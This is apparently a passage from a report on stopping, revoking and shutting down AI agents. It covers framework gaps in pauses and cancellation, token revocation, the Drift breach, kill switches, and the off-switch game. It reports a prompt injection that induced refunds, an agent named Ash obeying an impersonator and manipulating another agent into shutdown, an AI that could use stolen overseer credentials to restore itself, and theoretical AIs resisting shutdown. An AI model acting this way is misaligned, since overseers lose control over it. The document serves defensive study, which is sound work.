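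Khan calls this a *sibling leak* because the two actions belong to the same step of the workflow. It occurred in all five frameworks that have an approval pause. CrewAI only has a review after the tool has run, so the test did not apply to it.

The manager could not have stopped the email by answering faster, because it goes out during the step that raises the pause, before the framework returns control to the program that shows the manager the question. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect before the decision. The pause held back all 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path, and all 331 that LangGraph had scheduled on parallel paths for a later step.

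This seems to be how LangGraph's pause is meant to work, though developers could easily think otherwise. On LangChain's user forum, an answer in the thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution* explains that an approval pause never cancels parallel branches, but an error in one branch does. Another answer, in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, describes the pause as applying to the whole run. LangChain's documentation covers what to do when several branches pause at once, but it does not warn that actions running in parallel with a pause will still go ahead.

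Resuming a paused task can also repeat an action. Suppose the agent credits $50 to a customer's account and then, in the same step, asks the manager whether to close the complaint. When the manager approves, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning and credits another $50. Khan found this in both versions of LangGraph. LangChain documents this behaviour and advises developers to place such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's recorded completed work and did not repeat it, although LlamaIndex warns that a step interrupted midway will run again from the beginning.

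Cancellation failed in some form on all six frameworks. If a payment program takes ten seconds and an employee cancels the task after three, for example, the framework may confirm the cancellation but the payment still goes through seven seconds later. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a *worker thread*, a separate strand of the program that the framework could not interrupt. Tools written in an asynchronous style, which lets the framework interrupt them while they wait, stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, asynchronous tools also kept running after cancellation. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, and the employee has no way of knowing that.

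A timeout can fail in the same way. The framework reports that the payment has timed out, but the payment goes through afterwards. An employee who sees the timeout may well try again and pay twice. Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's own deadline function for them. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's framework rejected a time limit on any tool it could not interrupt. This is less convenient for developers, but they learn about the problem before anyone relies on the limit.

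| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Repeated action on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
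| CrewAI | No approval pause | No result | Yes, on a worker thread | Timeout reported only after the action |

### How often models make such plans

A sibling leak requires a model to request several actions at once. Khan gave models ten invented tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it requested the sensitive action, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash never. The task mattered at least as much as the model, and GPT-4o's rate on one clean-up task was 75%. These rates may not hold for newer models, which may plan differently.

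Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause a leak 1,200 times in total. The sensitive action took effect during the pause in 215 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The leak occurred every time a model requested the two actions together.

The 215 leaks confirm how LangGraph handles such a plan, but they are a poor guide to the risk in practice, because Khan's workflow had the approval step on one branch and the sensitive action on another. LangChain's examples put the pause before the sensitive action or inside the tool that performs it, and in the random workflows every action after the pause waited. In an agent built like LangChain's examples, the refund would wait for the manager while the harmless lookup ran. The danger would come from a second consequential action without its own pause, such as the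 email to the customer.

Models seldom made such plans on everyday tasks, so Khan calls the gap latent. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, other researchers' set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. They requested at least one sensitive action in 71 turns, never together with a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

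That may change, because nothing in the frameworks makes a model act one step at a time. Khan chose five tasks that each consist of two independent changes, such as releasing software and announcing it, and GPT-4o requested both changes in one turn in all 500 runs. Of the 165 τ-bench tasks that Khan examined, 60 need at least two changes. An attacker can also induce a model to request several actions at once. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's message, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini.

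Evidence from real users is more limited. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures: five about parallel pauses, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None describes a parallel action taking effect while somebody was still deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but these reports are not evidence that it has caused harm.

### A gate outside the framework

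Changing frameworks would solve only part of this. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records every completed step so that a task can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat the action when it resumed, but the other three failures still occurred. These failures don't contradict Temporal's documentation, and a tool that regularly reported its progress did stop when cancelled.

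Khan's repair is a gate called SoundGate. Like the RAX manager on Deep Space 1, it is a small program separate from the software it controls. Before a tool does anything consequential, it sends the gate an identifier for the task, a *key* that names the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the task, refuse.
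2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after the gate issues a release. A payment program on a worker thread may keep running after its task is cancelled, but the gate blocks its payment request. A timeout has the same effect if the software reports it to the gate as a cancellation.

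The gate can block a repeated action only if the repeat has the same key as the original. "Refund for order 1042" works because a restarted step produces the same key again. If the software generates a new key at each attempt, the gate registers a new action and releases it. Giving two different refunds the same key makes the gate refuse the second, which is a nuisance but at least visible.

The gate also relies on developers to specify which actions are sensitive. In the billing example, it would hold the email only if they had marked emails as needing approval. A LangGraph pause inside the email tool, which LangChain's documentation shows how to build, should also hold the email. For sibling leaks, the gate's main advantage is that one rule covers an action wherever it appears in the workflow. The case for the gate is stronger with late and repeated actions, which some of the frameworks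 could not reliably block.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gate blocked the failures that Khan had found in all six frameworks. To measure the gate's overhead, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations in which it approved every change immediately. It released all 20 changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical conversation took more than half a minute. In a separate load test, saving each decision to disk first, so that it would survive a crash, raised the typical delay to around 10 milliseconds.

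The gate cannot stop an action after releasing it. If an employee cancels the task just after the release, the payment is already in flight and may still go through. The gate shortens the period when this can happen from the tool's whole running time to the final call to the bank.

Tools must also refuse to act when they can't reach the gate. This delays refunds, which is usually acceptable. The pumping stations would have to switch to the fixed schedule if they lost their connection to the gate.

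### The tool that somebody forgot

All of these results assume complete mediation, meaning that every tool that can change something is connected to the gate. The connecting code is only about 22 lines of Python, but developers have to find all of those tools, which Khan concedes is the hard part in a large program. If they miss one, it bypasses the gate and nothing alerts them.

Khan wrote a program that looks for tools not connected to the gate, but it misses some kinds of call. A stronger method uses Linux to block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A tool that developers forgot to connect fails with an error the first time it tries to send something, so they find out. Tools can also act by writing to shared files or passing data to other programs on the same computer, and blocking those routes takes separate restrictions. Khan built and tested these too, but only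 on Linux.

Besides installing a gate at the waterworks, the city would therefore need to confine the agent's tools at the operating-system level and then check that an unconnected tool fails. Even then, cancelling a task would leave the agent's passwords and permissions valid.

### What Khan proved and what he tested

Khan proved that under the gate's decision rules, for any number of tasks and actions, the gate never releases a rejected action, never releases the same action twice, releases nothing from a cancelled task, and holds every action that needs approval until a decision arrives. A computer checked the proof. Khan also tested small cases with model checking, which Havelund and colleagues had used on Remote Agent, and found no violation. The largest case had about 75 million distinct states.

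The proofs concern a mathematical model of the rules. To test whether the actual program matches the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both and compared the results after each one, finding no differences. He also compared them in every state of a case with two tasks and two actions, and checked the program against every order in which two threads could reach it. This testing is strong, but it doesn't prove that the program always matches the model.

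Random testing and model checking each exposed a fault that ordinary tests had missed. Random testing found that the gate could release a held action when a tool resubmitted it as not needing approval, and then release it again when the manager's decision arrived. Model checking found a case in which a late rejection left an action recorded as both released and rejected.

Neither the proofs nor these tests establish that every tool uses the gate, or that the person approving an action is honest and understands the request. The gate checks that each decision carries a secret code, so a program without the code cannot forge an approval, but anyone who steals the code can approve any action.

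### Since July 2026

The study has one author, who also designed the repair and so had some incentive to find a problem that it would solve. He gave reviewers the test programs. The results were the same in at least three computing environments, but he ran those repeat tests himself. All six frameworks tested are open source. Hosted agent platforms, which run on the supplier's computers, don't let outsiders observe when an action takes effect, so it is unknown whether they do better or worse.

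No maintainer seems to have replied publicly to the study, and no other group seems to have repeated all of its tests. One of LangGraph's maintainers had already filed an issue about a related weakness involving steps with several pending approvals. The issue was still open in July, although the project had merged a partial fix. LangChain's documentation now covers release 1.2.12, several versions after the one Khan tested, and still describes a resumed step as restarting from its beginning.

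Other developers did reproduce one fault Khan had reported to LangGraph. If the program crashes while saving its progress, it may repeat an action it had already completed, and whether it does can vary between computers. By July there were three proposed fixes.

In August, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested newer releases. Two faults in earlier versions of LangGraph were gone, but it still repeated completed work after a crash. CrewAI also repeated completed work when it restored a saved task, although its documentation said it would not. Khan also found that when several processes delivered the same approval at the same moment, the action took effect once for almost every process. If two of the city's servers both passed on the manager's approval, the customer could receive two refunds. Khan's remedy is again a check outside the normal flow, which allows only the first process to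 claim the approval in a shared database to proceed.

Joshi's catalogue, published in November, offers some independent support for the view that stopping is hard to get right. One of its rules is that after a user presses Stop, the software must not start another tool or send another request to the model. Joshi applied the catalogue's 30-item checklist to Crewroom, a desktop agent program Joshi had built. Crewroom had passed a test of that central rule but failed the checklist's broader item on stopping, as well as 13 other items.

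## Revoking an AI agent's credentials and delegated permissions

Cancelling a task doesn't affect an agent's credentials, which are usually *tokens*, pieces of data that the agent sends with its requests. The usual standard is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. When the billing agent at the waterworks connects to the city's accounting service, an *authorisation server* issues it two tokens. The agent sends the *access token* with every request, and it typically expires within minutes or hours. The *refresh token* lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens.

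### How a service checks a token

The accounting service can check every token it receives with the authorisation server. It then detects a revocation at the next request, but each request takes longer, and the service can't check tokens while the server is down. Alternatively, the server can issue signed tokens that include an expiry time. The accounting service then checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server.

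The second method is faster but relies on old information. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, explains that a signature proves that the issuer made a statement, but not that the issuer still wants it honoured. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token after an administrator has disabled the agent's account. Nobody can remove the signature from copies already in circulation, so revoking the token means giving the service newer information than the token contains.

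*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised the request a program sends to tell an authorisation server that it no longer needs one of its tokens. The server then invalidates the token immediately. If the token is a refresh token and the server can revoke access tokens, it should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same permission. Lodderstedt's final draft acknowledges that some servers may learn of the invalidation later than others.

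This procedure suits a program that revokes its own tokens when it no longer needs them. In a lock-out, that program is the one under suspicion, so the operator has to revoke its tokens from the server's side. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool or an outside identity provider can send to the server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login.

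### How many actions a revoked token allows

Suppose the agent acts 20 times a minute and an administrator revokes its tokens at a random moment. The number of further actions depends on how the services find out:

| Arrangement | Average time until the agent loses access | Further actions on average | Further actions at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, services check expiry only | 30 minutes | 600 | 1,200 |
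| 5-minute token, services check expiry only | 2.5 minutes | 50 | 100 |
| Revocation notice reaches every service in 10 seconds | 10 seconds | about 3 | 4 |

The averages in the first two rows are the rate multiplied by half the token's lifetime. They assume that the agent works at a steady pace, holds one token at a time, replaces it only when it expires and can't obtain another after the revocation. They also assume that the timing of the revocation is unrelated to the token's age, so that on average half its lifetime remains.

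Real agents may take more actions than this after revocation, because many programs renew tokens early to avoid interruptions. If this agent renewed its 60-minute token after 30 minutes, the token would have 45 minutes left on average, enough for 900 actions. An intruder who noticed the revocation might also speed up.

A 5-minute token needs twelve times as many renewals as a 60-minute one. With these short-lived tokens, if the authorisation server fails for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it loses its authority. The pumps would then switch to their fixed schedule, which is tolerable occasionally but not every week.

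Short token lifetimes are still needed with fast revocation notices, because a notice may not reach every service. If an agent spreads its actions evenly over ten services and one never receives the notice, the average number of further actions with a 60-minute token rises from about 3 to about 63, nearly all of them at that one service. With a 5-minute token, it rises only to about 8. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the same point about agents that deal with other organisations, noting that the expiry time limits how long someone unaware of a revocation can keep accepting the credential.

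### Notices that arrive but go no further

A service can miss a revocation even when the issuer has confirmation that the notice arrived. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system in which eight gateways checked an agent's requests to change files and database records. Two receivers took in revocation notices, and each passed them to four gateways. The researchers used a firewall rule to block only the second receiver's messages to its gateways.

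The second receiver still confirmed the notice and stored it. Its four gateways had not received the notice, so they let through all 112 requests assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Once the researchers lifted the block and the notice reached the gateways, no request took effect. About half the requests got through because the design gave the second receiver half the gateways, so the proportion does not indicate how often this happens in practice. The result does show that a confirmation of receipt is poor evidence that an agent has lost its access.

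The team also ran a live agent on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and revoked its authority after its first request. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further requests and the gateways refused all of them. When the notice did not reach them, the agent made 344 further requests, and 145 changes took effect.

Liu, Yu and Zhang count a revocation as complete only when two conditions are met. Every gateway on a fixed list must have reported that it is enforcing the revocation, and a separate check of the files and databases must have found no further change during a set period. For the city, the separate check would mean watching the pumps as well as the gate's log.

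### The order in the supplier's queue

Even if every service refuses the old token, work that the agent has already handed over may still take effect, like the queued message in Zhu and Wang's example. This can happen even if the operator cancels the task, ends the process and revokes the token. A cancellation shows only that a service accepted a request to stop, and a second credential that the agent obtained using the revoked token may still work.

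The example has a further difficulty, because two users share the worker program that acts on the message. At the waterworks, this could be a purchasing program that the water AI and the billing department both use. Before the lock-out, the AI has the program reserve a delivery of chlorine, and a message confirming the order goes into a queue. After the lock-out, the program picks up the message and turns the reservation into an order.

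Deleting the purchasing program would stop the chlorine order, but it would also prevent the billing department from buying envelopes. If staff leave the program alone because the billing department is entitled to use it, the chlorine order may go through under that department's permission. A correct lock-out has to block the chlorine order and still allow the envelope purchases, even though the same program handles both.

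Zhu and Wang's protocol revokes an AI's permissions in several steps. The issuer first retires the AI's grant, the original permission from which its tokens and its helpers' permissions derive. It permanently records this and issues nothing more under that grant. It also makes a fixed list of the services the AI's work could reach and the messages in transit between them.

The system then finds everything that relies on the retired grant. Its records have to show which permission each piece of work is using, because the purchasing program could use either. Work may move to another permission only through a new decision that covers exactly the same operation. The billing department could take over the chlorine order only if it was entitled to buy chlorine and somebody approved the change.

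Next, each service installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects the retired grant at the moment an action would take effect. Requests the service accepted before installing the fence remain valid, but the service must issue a receipt for each one so that staff know what they may have to undo.

Finally, the services account for work in transit. Two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them, if the sender reports just before sending it and the recipient reports just before receiving it. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique ID and requires a matching record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

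The services send signed reports, and a verifier combines them into one of three verdicts:

- *Finished* means that every service on the list has its fence in place and has accounted for all its work and messages.
- *Not finished* means that the verifier has found something that is still live, such as an unclaimed message.
- *Cannot tell* means that it has found nothing live, but that a report is missing or contradictory.

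Waiting longer never turns "cannot tell" into "finished". If the chlorine supplier doesn't answer, somebody has to telephone.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 short scenarios. In the most informative ones, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone intervened. In two runs they only cancelled the task, and the action took effect after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. In one run they retired the grant but installed no fence, and the action again took effect. In both runs with a fence, the service refused the action. A fence also remained effective after a restart and against a program working from an outdated copy of the records.

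Six of the 17 scenarios ended in "finished", three in "not finished" and two in "cannot tell". The other six were the two runs with only a cancellation and four checks that the system rejected inputs such as invented messages and altered certificate requests. All 17 produced the expected result. A separately written checker confirmed these results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified to test it.

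These tests show that the rules work together as intended, but not that real companies' services could follow them, because every "action" was a harmless entry in a local file and no outside provider took part. Zhu and Wang also proved that the verdict "finished" is never wrong if the list of services is complete and every fence works. The proof does not cover a forgotten path, a limitation any gate would share. If a supplier offers no way to check or block an order, the verdict stays at "cannot tell" indefinitely, because the situation can look the same from outside whether or not an order is still coming.

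The city also has a legal reason to telephone the supplier. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a principal who presented the agent as authorised can still be bound to someone who deals with it in good faith, unaware of the revocation. The city might therefore have to pay for chlorine that the AI ordered after losing its authority.

### Helpers, copies and backups

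Agents often pass part of their authority to other agents, and an operator who withdraws that authority can cut off too many agents or too few. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise a messaging agent, which authorises a printing agent. The operator then withdraws the scheduling agent's permission to use the messaging agent. A common approach is to cut off every agent further down the chain, which would disable the messaging and printing agents even though the billing agent's authorisation still covers them.

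*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes an exact rule for which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation. It represents all the agents and delegations as a network *G*, with the original sources of authority as its roots, and defines reach(*G*) as the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a root. If someone withdraws delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are reach(*G*) minus reach(*G* without *e*), meaning those that had a chain before and have none now. In this example, no agent should lose authority.

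Revocation can cut off too few agents when the chain of delegation crosses into another organisation. If the messaging agent had authority only from the scheduling agent, and the printing agent belonged to an outside firm, the city's own system might disable the messaging agent but miss the printing agent. Withdrawing several delegations at once can also leave agents active that should be cut off. Removing either the scheduling agent's or the billing agent's delegation alone cuts off nobody, but removing both cuts off the messaging and printing agents. Software that handles the two withdrawals separately and combines the results would disable neither.

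The VERA team ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in the LangGraph framework, and 13 of them included an agent with more than one source of authority. Over 500 runs, their rule preserved 320 of these shared agents that the usual approach would have cut off. The team chose the workflows, so these figures don't show how common shared agents are.

The rule suits the routine withdrawal of one permission. In an emergency, the operator distrusts the scheduling agent as a whole and should revoke every permission it has given. The messaging agent may also still hold a bad instruction from earlier, which its valid authority from the billing agent would let it carry out. It would be safer to suspend shared helpers briefly, clear their pending work and then restore those that still have valid authority from another source.

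Permissions are harder to track when an agent copies or replaces itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified versions of itself. If each inherits the permission, together they can spend 200. A descendant that was offline during a revocation may reconnect with a saved permission. A service that identifies agents by a fingerprint of their software would also accept a restored backup of an agent that used to have authority, because the two programs are identical. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, successors share what is left of the original allowance, and a restored version counts as a new agent that needs new permission.

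### The Salesloft Drift revocation

In August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the OAuth tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent, for all its customers at once, after an intruder obtained the tokens and used them to copy customers' data. Drift, made by the software company Salesloft, talks to potential buyers on companies' websites. It held the tokens so that it could record these conversations in its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer data.

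The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

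The companies revoked the chat agent's access because an intruder was using it, though nobody accused the agent itself of misbehaving. They could do this without deleting Drift's software or taking Salesforce offline. Revoking every token also cut off customers whose data nobody had touched, but identifying the stolen tokens first would have given the intruder more time with access.

The revocation stopped the use of those tokens, but the intruder had searched the stolen data for other credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service, and these remained valid until each customer found and replaced them. Drift also had tokens for other services. On 28 August, Google announced that the intruder had used some of them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift.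 Salesloft had initially indicated that only customers who used Drift with Salesforce were affected, but Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly compromised.

With an inventory of everything Drift could reach, that advice might have come a week earlier. The intruder deleted the queries used to extract data, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so investigators still had good records.

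### What commercial switches turn off

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for AI agents, but they use the term for quite different things. In the version from Okta, which manages logins for other companies, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. If the administrator does not revoke them, they remain usable for another 30 minutes on average (first row of the table). The switch has no automatic trigger, though Okta plans to add one.

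GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes a more selective tool. Administrators on the code-hosting service previously had to revoke all of a user's credentials at once. They can now revoke just one type, such as personal access tokens, for one person or a whole organisation. This disrupts less work, but it works only if the administrator knows which type the agent or intruder has been using, so revoking everything is safer when the type is unknown.

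Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, is unusually clear about what its revocation button misses. *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* explains that the button revokes existing OAuth tokens, except those issued without a refresh token, but leaves personal access tokens, browser sessions and the separate tokens used by build agents untouched. The button also cuts off the administrator's own OAuth access, including the command-line tool. Staff who planned to use that tool for the rest of the response would lose their own controls too, as the 737 MAX pilots did.

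*Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, by the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft, describes cutting agents off at gateways between them and the AI models they use. One rule flags suspicious behaviour, such as leaking personal data. If a person then decides to quarantine the agent, a second rule blocks its requests to the model. Without the model, the agent can't plan its next step. But the block doesn't revoke the agent's tokens for other services, so anyone with copies can still use them.

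According to Axios, MuleSoft says of its switch, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." But according to the product's instructions, the switch protects only gateways where an administrator has installed the second rule, and it recognises an agent only if the identity in its token matches exactly. It would not stop an agent that reached a model by another route or obtained a token under another name. The feature also works only on gateways that customers run themselves.

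In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a switch that ends an agent's process, prevents it from restarting and blocks its network access. The switch acts on the agent's program as well as its permissions. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes a sceptic, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, who says the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Mitiga also sells security services, but the Drift case supports him, because the revocation came twelve days after the first known theft.

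The products also differ in how administrators restore an agent's access. MuleSoft lets an administrator restore a quarantined agent in seconds. For software from the search company Elastic, *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* says that restoring access requires a new registration and new credentials. Quick restoration is appropriate after a false alarm, but if an intruder may have copied the credentials, restoring the old ones could let the intruder back in.

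### Cutting off the wrong agent

Automatic revocation is faster than waiting for an administrator, but it can cut off an agent that has done nothing wrong. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a system that placed a fake key as bait on a web page for developers, where a careless developer might have left a real one. If a program used the fake key, a gateway blocked that program for 15 minutes, on the theory that honest users have no reason to touch the key.

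In the main experiment, a small language model tried to export protected records. It succeeded in all 20 attempts when the page contained the real key and in none of 20 when Ghifiardi had removed the page. It also failed in all 20 attempts with the fake key in place, so the trap prevented no more exports than removing the page did. But the trap also identified the attacker, and the gateway cut the model off in 19 of those 20 attempts.

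In a later trial, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the system together. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the developers' page anyway, used the fake key it found there and lost its access. In another trial with a different model, the legitimate agent read the page but did not use the fake key. One trial of each kind, with small models, is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

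Even a low false-positive rate would matter, because most agents are not compromised. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and an intruder controls one of them. If the trap catches that one and 2% of the others also trigger it, the system cuts off five agents, four of them wrongly.

Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses for this reason, and the 15-minute limit reduces the harm from mistakes. But a real attacker also regains access when the time is up, without anyone approving it, so the measure isn't a lock-out. The city could have the trap suspend an agent at once and alert an engineer, and keep the suspension in force until the engineer decides whether to lift it. For the water AI, a mistaken suspension would mean running the pumps on their fixed schedule for a few hours.

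### Forged stop orders

A person can also cause a wrongful revocation on purpose. If anyone can order the waterworks to cut off its AI, a rival or prankster can do so, much as someone can lock everyone out by repeatedly entering wrong codes. A forged order can do even more damage when the agent itself carries it out.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the agent that obeyed a stranger was called Ash and worked on the chat service Discord for an owner named Chris. A researcher posing as the owner changed their display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. Ash refused in the channel where they had already been talking, because it noticed that the account still had the same permanent user number. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, accepted the name as proof of identity and obeyed.

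Several researchers had already failed to impersonate the owner, so a few failed attempts would have been misleading evidence that the agent was safe. The stranger's success was also the opposite of a lock-out, since the agent lost its memory and its authority passed to someone who should never have had it.

In another experiment, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared rulebook that the researcher could edit, then added a "security test day" when Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. An agent that accepts stop orders by message may therefore receive forged ones from other agents as well as from people.

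A gate can guard against forged orders by checking their digital signatures, as Ghifiardi's gateway did. It rejected a false alert the attacker sent in the sensor's name, a control message with an invalid signature, and a genuine message sent a second time. Without a check for repeated messages, anyone who recorded a real stop order could use it to stop the pumps again a week later. The gateway also ignored orders more than 30 seconds old.

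In a single test on a cloud server, an attacker with a valid key triggered the alarm, and about a third of a second later the gateway refused the attacker's first request. Another program using the gateway completed all 100 of its requests.

A signature proves only that someone had the right key, so attackers have reason to target the people who can give the order. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that overseers need broad privileges, which makes their logins valuable to attackers. An AI agent with access to poorly secured tools might also find an overseer's credentials and use them to bypass oversight. In the waterworks example, the AI could then approve its own return to service.

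The city can make its signing keys harder to steal by putting them on small physical devices that engineers carry. Any engineer on duty should be able to stop the AI alone, but the city can keep the two-person rule for restoring its authority. The rules should differ because a forged stop puts the pumps on a safe schedule for a while, whereas a forged restoration gives control back to a system that nobody trusts.

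## The off-switch game and a system's reasons to accept being cut off

Gates, codes and signed orders limit what an AI can do after people take away its authority. Designers can also try to build an AI that has no reason to get around those limits. Researchers have studied this mostly for complete shutdown, using simple mathematical models. The best known is the off-switch game, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

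In such models, a system prefers one outcome to another only in the sense that its program ranks the first higher and chooses actions accordingly.

### A human, a robot and a switch

The game has two players, a human and a robot that is considering one action. In the waterworks, the action might be a new pumping plan. It is worth some amount U to the human, positive if the plan helps and negative if it does harm. The robot's program aims at whatever is best for the human, but it has only probabilities for U, because people cannot write down everything they care about. The robot has three options:

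- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Let E[U] stand for the expected value of U, the average of its possible values weighted by the robot's probabilities. Without the human, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so the best it can do is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). A human who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields max(U, 0) in each case, and E[max(U, 0)] on average. The value of deferring is the difference:

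E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from deferring can't be negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as what the robot could get by deciding alone. If the robot thinks its action could either help or harm, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose the robot estimates that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action when U is −10. Disabling the switch would therefore reduce the expected value by 4.

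The human's decision is valuable because it carries information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected result of deferring would be a weighted average of the results of acting and switching off, so it could never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike. A system that treats a person's command as a fault, as the executive on Deep Space 1 did, likewise learns nothing from the command about whether its action was a good idea.

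### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human blocks a good plan with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting, when e reaches 0.4, so the robot does better by acting than by deferring if e is any higher.

A more confident robot stops deferring at a much lower rate of supervisor error, e. If it gives its plan a 0.95 probability of being good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it stops deferring at e = 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, this limit equals the robot's estimate of its chance of being wrong. The less confident robot would therefore defer to an engineer who misjudges one plan in ten, but the more confident one would bypass her.

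The size of the possible harm matters too. If a bad plan did 100 units of harm instead of 10, the confident robot would get 4.5 by acting and 9.5 − 14.5e by deferring, so deferring would be better as long as e was below about 0.34. Even a confident system can have a good reason to defer if it gives enough weight to a rare disaster.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found a similar pattern. Ignoring the human can even be right. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain what she wants.

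Designers can't simply make the robot doubt everything, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose plans worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a system will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

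The robot's uncertainty also has to include the right possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in specifying the goals a system might have can remove its reason to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the game, in which a machine works out people's goals from their behaviour.) Suppose the city's programmers left the water AI uncertain about how people weigh water pressure against electricity costs, but forgot about water quality. An engineer cuts the AI off because its plan is stirring up sediment in the pipes. The plan is good under every goal the AI allows for, so its software can only class her decision as a mistake.

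Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised a similar objection in *Corrigibility* before the game appeared. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and who assume they can complain if it behaves alarmingly. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

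### If the system loses only its authority

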